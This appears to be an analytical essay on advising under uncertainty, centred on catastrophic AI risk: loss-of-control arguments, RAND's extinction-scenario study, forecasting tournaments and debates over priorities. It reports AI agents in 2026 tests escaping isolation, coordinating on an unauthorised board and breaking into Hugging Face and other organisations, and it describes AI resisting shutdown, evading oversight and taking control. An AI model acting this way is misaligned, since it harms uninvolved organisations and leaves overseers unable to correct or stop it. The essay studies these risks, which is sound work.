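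This is good advice for speculative scenarios. "Nobody has shown whether a self-copying machine could live outdoors" is defensible, and people with opposite hopes for nanotechnology can agree on it. It also avoids Newcomb's mistake of presenting a doubt about existing methods as a conclusion about every method.

Hedging can make advice less useful, though. If an adviser reports only that the probability of a disaster lies somewhere between zero and 10 per cent, officials may be no better able to decide than before. A narrower range would help them more but is more likely to be wrong, so the adviser has to consider which matters more. In everyday life, people reasonably treat a claim as settled if there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is mistaken, but that may not be secure enough when the claim concerns a catastrophe. Ord and his colleagues showed that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw can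 dominate the risk when the claim is that an experiment will not destroy the world.

Betz could answer that the adviser should report that chance as well, and let officials decide whether it is acceptable. This is often possible, and it leaves the most important value judgements to officials. But the adviser still has to judge which doubts are worth mentioning, because no report can list every doubtful slide and every assumption. An adviser who knows what the decision is about can at least mention the doubts that might change it.

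### Two people who agree on 0.5 per cent

A small example shows how much of a disagreement can come from values. Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss of L units, and a precaution that costs 1 unit would certainly prevent it. By the earlier rule for when attention is worthwhile, the precaution is worth taking, on average, if p is greater than 1/L.

Anna and Ben agree that the probability of the disaster is 0.5 per cent. Anna thinks it would cause a loss of 100, so she would pay for the precaution only if the probability were above 1 per cent. Ben puts the loss at 1,000, so his threshold is 0.1 per cent. Anna therefore refuses the precaution and Ben wants it, and both are consistent. If Anna calls the disaster "not a realistic possibility" and Ben calls it "a real danger", they will seem to disagree about whether it can happen, although they give it the same probability.

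More evidence about feasibility could still end their dispute. If engineers found a flaw in the scenario that reduced p to 0.05 per cent, Ben would expect to lose only 0.5 units without the precaution, and would join Anna in refusing it. If new experiments raised p to 2 per cent, Anna would expect to lose 2 units and would join Ben in taking it. Their different estimates of the loss lead them to different decisions only when p is between 0.1 and 1 per cent.

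Their disagreement about the loss may also be partly about facts. Suppose Anna expects 100 deaths and counts each as a loss of 1 unit, while Ben expects 250 deaths and counts each as 4 units:

| | Deaths expected | Loss per death | Total loss | Expected loss at 0.5% | Takes the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.5 | No |
| Ben | 250 | 4 | 1,000 | 5 | Yes |
| Anna, if she accepts Ben's death toll | 250 | 1 | 250 | 1.25 | Yes |
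| Ben, if he accepts Anna's death toll | 100 | 4 | 400 | 2 | Yes |

The number of deaths is a question of fact that doctors and engineers can investigate, while how much to spend to prevent each death is a question of value. If a study persuades Anna that 250 people would die, she will take the precaution too, and the dispute will end even though she still gives each death a quarter of the weight that Ben does. If the study instead persuades Ben that only 100 would die, he will still want the precaution and Anna will still refuse it. Their remaining disagreement is entirely about values, so another study of the death toll would not settle it.

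Anna and Ben can work this out only if their adviser gives them the numbers. An adviser who calls the risk "negligible" has taken Anna's side, perhaps without noticing. Reporting 0.5 per cent is better, but suppose that figure depends on how someone read a few doubtful results, and that another defensible reading gives 1.5 per cent. Anna would take the precaution at 1.5 per cent. If the adviser leaves out the second reading, she will refuse the precaution without knowing that her decision depended on which reading the adviser reported.

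## Catastrophic scenarios from advanced AI

People who argue about catastrophic risk from advanced AI often have different questions in mind. One person doubts that a catastrophe could happen, another thinks it too unlikely to plan for, and a third mainly objects that the risk gets more attention than the harm AI already causes. Evidence that answers one of them may be irrelevant to the others.

### Misuse and loss of control

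*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways AI might lead to human extinction. One is through misuse of an AI system or an accident with one, for example if a terrorist group uses it to help make a biological weapon. The system would not need to be smarter than people in general, only to supply expertise the group lacked.

The other scenario is that an AI system pursues a goal that conflicts with human interests and nobody can stop it. The usual argument begins with the difficulty of specifying exactly what we want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and found that he could not eat. A capable system would be more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that was, if it kept running and had more resources, so it might resist people who tried to correct it or switch it off. If AI systems also learned to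 improve themselves, they might quickly become superintelligent, meaning far better than people at almost every intellectual task. By then it might be too late to regain control. Any of these steps could fail to happen, although some could happen in more than one way.

### Four kinds of objection

| Typical objection | What it denies | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "People would just switch it off." | That the catastrophe is feasible | An AI system that people failed to notice or stop |
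| "It could happen, but it's very far-fetched." | That it is probable enough to matter | Good evidence that the probability is not tiny |
| "Nobody can put a number on it." | That estimates are useful | A way of checking the estimates |
| "AI is already hurting people." | That it should come before present harms | Evidence that the two do not compete for attention |

Some people dismiss catastrophic scenarios from advanced AI because they think people would switch the system off, and others because AI is already hurting people. Only the first objection is a claim about what can happen. Someone who objects that AI is already hurting people can accept every step of the argument for catastrophe, so they have no reason to change their mind if catastrophe turns out to be feasible.

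### Whether people could switch it off

In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, responded to the idea of extinction by AI by asking whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. The psychologist Steven Pinker answers the threat of an evil, all-powerful computer by saying that we shouldn't build one. Blake Richards, an AI researcher, and his co-authors add that a superintelligence would have a reason to keep us alive, because it would need people to supply its electricity and chips until the whole economy ran without human labour.

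The checkpoints argument, as Swoboda and his colleagues call it, is that AI could destroy humanity only after people made a series of choices, each of which they could make differently. They would have to build a superintelligence, let it control its own supplies, automate the economy, give it access to dangerous weapons and fail to shut it down.

Swoboda and colleagues are unconvinced by the checkpoints that come after someone has built a superintelligence, because it would be better than people at planning and persuasion. It might, for example, make money on financial markets or manipulate public opinion. But this reply relies largely on the definition of superintelligence. People would unsurprisingly be unable to outwit a system that is better than them at nearly everything. Whether anyone will build such a system is a separate question, and people might be able to stop a less capable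 one.

The earlier checkpoints are more promising, but people may not use them to intervene. Pinker's advice works only if everyone who could build a dangerous system recognises the danger beforehand and decides not to build it. People are unlikely to watch for a danger they have already dismissed, so anyone who relies on checkpoints has a reason to study what might happen at them. By 2023 Schmidt himself was calling AI an existential risk, though he mainly meant malicious use.

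### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In 2025 the RAND Corporation published a study of whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led it, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to refute it by constructing one.

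The team asked whether AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try, and considered three means: nuclear war, disease and climate change. The collapse of civilisation did not count, because some people would survive it. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover.

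Vermeer and colleagues concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if AI launched every warhead in the world. They judged engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, although isolated communities would be hard to reach. They found that ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, but that a deliberate industrial effort to heat the planet could in principle make it uninhabitable. These findings partly undermined their hypothesis that no scenario could be described in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer stresses that each scenario would be immensely difficult to carry out and could not happen by accident.

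The team also listed four things an AI system would need in order to succeed:

- the extinction of humanity as an objective
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people after society had collapsed

Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI system with all four, perhaps without meaning to. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a news report, summarised the study as finding that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. Vermeer's team had asked what AI might ever be able to do, and they doubted that forecasts of extinction were much use, so the finding should not be mistaken for a forecast.

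The Existential Risk Observatory, which warns the public about such dangers, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that a very capable AI system need not limit itself to the three means that RAND studied. This is a fair criticism of any reassurance drawn from the study, since ruling out some routes to extinction does not rule out the rest. But "it would think of something" does not describe a mechanism, and a superintelligence would still have to obey the laws of physics. A reader of the reply asked for at least one example.

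The Observatory's more important objection is that an AI system could take control without killing many people. It cites the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or roughly 1 in 8,000 of the country's 9 million inhabitants. Once in control, the AI system could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

The example shows that conquerors do not need to kill everyone, but the Germans had an army on the ground, and it is unclear what an AI system would use instead. The Germans also lost control of the country within five years. RAND's study can't establish how feasible a lasting takeover is, because the team looked only at ways to kill everyone.

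Vermeer does not think the possibility of extinction is a reason to stop developing AI, because people care a great deal about the benefits. This fits Gardiner's view that planning for the worst case makes sense only for people who care relatively little about what they would give up. Vermeer does recommend AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons and better pandemic monitoring, all of which would be useful even if AI never posed a threat of extinction.

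### The break-ins of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as running programs, with little supervision. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored.

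Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

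These incidents show that agents can get past restrictions, co-operate in large numbers and break into organisations that nobody told them to attack. In Betz's term, these possibilities are now verified. The incidents provide mixed evidence on Schmidt's question, since people noticed and intervened, but OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents were responsible.

Lasting loss of control and extinction are still conjecture. Of the four items on RAND's list, the break-ins come closest to control over physical systems, but breaking into a company's computers is far less than running its factories. The agents also depended on people for computers and electricity. The developers were testing the agents on hacking, so they did intend them to attack something, though not these targets.

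Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) describes recent agents as acting "autonomously and maliciously". METR's account of the July attack suggests that malice is the wrong word, since the agents seem to have been more focused on their test than on harming Hugging Face. This is not very reassuring, because the usual argument for loss of control requires only that an AI system pursue a goal by means that people did not intend.

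Axios also reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut them down. The review came out in February, before the July attack. The attack is evidence of progress at getting into real-world systems and perhaps at evading oversight, but it provides much less evidence about long-term planning or resisting shutdown.

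Experts disagree more about future systems. The first edition of the review, published in January 2025, found that some experts considered loss of control implausible and others considered it likely. A third group thought it had a modest probability but deserved attention because it would be so serious.

The break-ins are also a precedent, so they will probably make a takeover seem more possible to many people. How much more possible it should seem depends on whether a takeover would resemble the break-ins closely or only superficially, as a brain transplant resembles a heart transplant.

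### What probability forecasters give to extinction

People who accept that an AI catastrophe is feasible can still disagree about its probability by a factor of 100 or more. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 participants made forecasts and tried to persuade each other over several months. Some were experts on a particular danger, and others were *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of predicting world events.

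In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report forecasts of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3 per cent, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid people for persuading others.

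Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent is 38 times Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, it implies about 30 million expected deaths. Someone who calls extinction by AI too unlikely to count therefore has to use a very high threshold or reject both the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a competition essay, Bates argues that averages exaggerate the risk of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI. He reasons that the probability of each step towards catastrophe is very uncertain, so a few high estimates can dominate an average. His best estimate of the risk is about 1.6 per cent, and he thinks it is more likely than not below 3 per cent.

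Suppose an analyst considers three estimates of the risk equally credible: 0.1, 1 and 20 per cent. Their average is:

(0.1 + 1 + 20) / 3 ≈ 7 per cent

Two of the three estimates are far below this average, so the analyst can truthfully say that the risk is probably no more than 1 per cent. A decision based on expected loss should still use the average, because there is a 1 in 3 chance that the high estimate is correct. Bates's way of presenting the risk is more useful for deciding whether to do research first. If a study could show which estimate was right, people could take expensive precautions only if they needed them.

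### The case against using these numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore all estimates of the probability of human extinction by AI. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for this risk. They do not claim that an AI catastrophe is impossible, or even improbable.

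Nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI, so nobody can estimate its probability the way insurers do, by counting past accidents involving similar drivers. The rate at which animal species die out is little help in judging whether anyone will lose control of a superintelligence. Scientists can sometimes calculate a probability from theory, as they do for large asteroids by combining physics with the frequency of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.

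That leaves the forecaster's personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor show why a good record on everyday questions is not enough reason to trust it. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1 per cent. That forecaster would overstate a 1 in a million danger by a factor of 10,000. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster had the higher logarithmic score.

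That number assumes the two forecasters answer different sets of questions. If both answer the same questions, luck affects them more equally, and a similar calculation gives roughly 100,000 forecasts. If all the events also have probabilities below 1 per cent, about 1,000 forecasts would be enough. So people could test forecasters on rare events with some effort, but they still could not be sure that someone good at predicting rare floods or bank failures would be good at predicting extinction by AI.

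Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the existing estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about existential risks are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also imposes an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to choose a higher number. They do not examine reasons why estimates might be too low. They argue that the burden of proof is on people who want governments to restrict AI, since a government has to be able to explain its restrictions to the people they disadvantage.

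Rudner's reasoning about belt buckles and poisons implies that that burden should depend on whether wrongly restricting AI would be worse than wrongly allowing a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor may have a good answer, but they would have to compare the harms of these two errors as well as question the estimates.

One reader objected that uncertainty also weakens the case against restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a claim about the probability of something unprecedented. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and the reader replied that governments should also choose policies that would do good if the risk were high.

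Another reader pointed out that the estimates are even harder to use because it is unclear what "no precautions" would mean for AI. The chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it has a clear meaning. But people build AI, and companies try to make it controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. A forecaster who gives extinction a probability of 1 per cent may be assuming that people will work hard to prevent it. A government that cancelled this work because of the estimate would be making a mistake, since the risk would then be higher than 1 per cent.

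Forecasts can still be useful for questions whose answers people will be able to check. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that numerical forecasts of AI progress let people find out who is usually right. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI progress can help governments, as long as they cover results that matter outside a test.

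### What forecasters got wrong

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), participants had clearly underestimated progress in AI. Four of these questions asked how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and when it would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts had given the actual results a probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. AI systems reached the Olympiad standard in July 2025, a result to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

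The participants did not underestimate technology in general. They greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air by 2024 and how cheap hydrogen made with renewable electricity would be. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that recent trends would continue.

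*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) reports a similar error in the institute's later survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and other specialists. In November and December 2025, the institute asked them how well AI would do on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best system to solve 14 per cent of them in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

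This was a single small test. A reader pointed out that it had only 15 problems, so 33 per cent means five. Earlier systems had solved three of those five between them, though no single system had solved more than one. The error is stronger evidence as part of a pattern that includes the tournament than on its own.

Forecasters can revise their views. In the tournament, the superforecasters were more sceptical than the experts. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 an AI system would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert expected this by 2030.

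The test results do not show that the superforecasters also underestimated the risk of extinction. Extinction requires both a very capable AI system and a failure to control it. Suppose a forecaster gave such a system a 40 per cent chance of existing by 2100, and extinction a 1 per cent chance if it does, for an overall estimate of 0.4 per cent. If progress turned out to be so fast that the system was certain to exist, the estimate would rise only to 1 per cent. It would rise further if fast progress left less time to make the system safe, but that is a judgement about safety, which the test results do not settle.

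The most accurate participants also disagreed about the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how well people did on the 38 short-term questions and how much long-term risk they expected. Short-term accuracy is therefore little help in choosing between the estimates of 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent.

### Dark speculation

General forecasts of "extinction by AI" may depend on which stories come to mind. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a procedure that might reduce this problem. They think the main difficulty with AI risk is that nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Regulators assessing a new drug know what liver damage looks like and need to find out how often the drug causes it, but there are possible AI disasters that nobody has thought of.

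One proposal is to split the assessment of catastrophic AI risks between two teams. The first writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, including what would cause each one and what might stop it. The second, made up of insurance underwriters, estimates how likely each catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers combine the results, and the teams then repeat the process. The American government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 it described a hypothetical attack on Atlanta, specifying the street corner and wind direction, and asked insurers how much they would have to pay.

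The mathematics comes from insurance. If disasters of some kind happen at random and independently, with losses that do not depend on how often they happen, then:

expected total loss = expected number of disasters × average loss per disaster

If underwriters think a certain AI disaster would happen once in 500 years on average and cause $100 billion of damage each time, they would expect 0.02 disasters over ten years, and so a loss of $2 billion. The formula is simple, but nobody can estimate the frequency or the damage until somebody has described the disaster.

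Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. A company that plans only for what has already happened ignores the second and third groups. Each round of speculation moves some disasters from the third group to the second. Writing a scenario down can also calm people, because underwriters may find that it depends on something very unlikely.

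Keeping the teams apart should help, since people who have spent weeks on a story may come to believe it. But the underwriters still have to read it, and the conjunction fallacy suggests that causal detail could make them overestimate its probability. They could guard against this by estimating the probability of the general type of disaster before reading the story. They would also have to avoid double-counting a disaster that appears in two scenarios.

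Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies here too. An underwriter with no similar cases to count is guessing, even if the event is well defined. The procedure is therefore most promising for disasters with familiar parts, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, because insurers already know something about blackouts. It is much less helpful for extinction, which nobody could insure against.

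### Whether warnings distract from present harms

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It called for discussion of "actual risks", by which it meant harms that AI was already causing. *Big Bang, Low Bar* criticises the editorial as an attempt to dismiss the question. The word "actual" assumes part of what is in dispute, because a catastrophe that has not happened may still be a real risk.

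Swoboda and his colleagues reconstruct the objection as a claim that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate public debate, helps companies steer that debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet. They find little evidence for any of these. For example, ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the boom in investment. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks, which is the opposite of the fourth effect.

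Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that interest in AI ethics grew or held steady while existential risk got more attention. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because interest in present harms might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. They accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data may do little to prevent a catastrophe.

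Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments in 2024. The 10,800 participants, from the United States and Britain, saw five news items about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits, or saw none.

People who read about catastrophe became more inclined to think AI could cause one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not become consistently less concerned about immediate harms. In the second study, with 3,000 people, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests. In the third study, with 4,800 people, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Every group in that study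 thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

The survey of the public is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people stop worrying about bias or job losses. But Nordmann's argument from scarce attention was about how ethicists spend their time, and a survey of the public can't show how researchers divide their careers or how governments divide their budgets.

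Warnings of extinction may also get little attention in the first place. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and policy groups, argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. They say the public becomes more concerned when it hears about jobs, relationships and mental health.

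Another objection about priorities is that nobody needs to study superintelligence separately, because AI can be catastrophic only if people are careless, short-sighted or malicious, and there are already good reasons to guard against those failings. Swoboda and his colleagues reply that separate groups of researchers might each act sensibly and still create a danger when someone combined their work. If the objector calls that carelessness too, nearly every technological disaster is due to human failings, and the objection doesn't help anyone decide which failings to correct.

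People have to know how a catastrophe might happen to correct the right failings. For example, isolating AI agents carefully during a test is ordinary good practice, but a tester who had never imagined hundreds of agents working together would have had little reason to check whether they could message each other.
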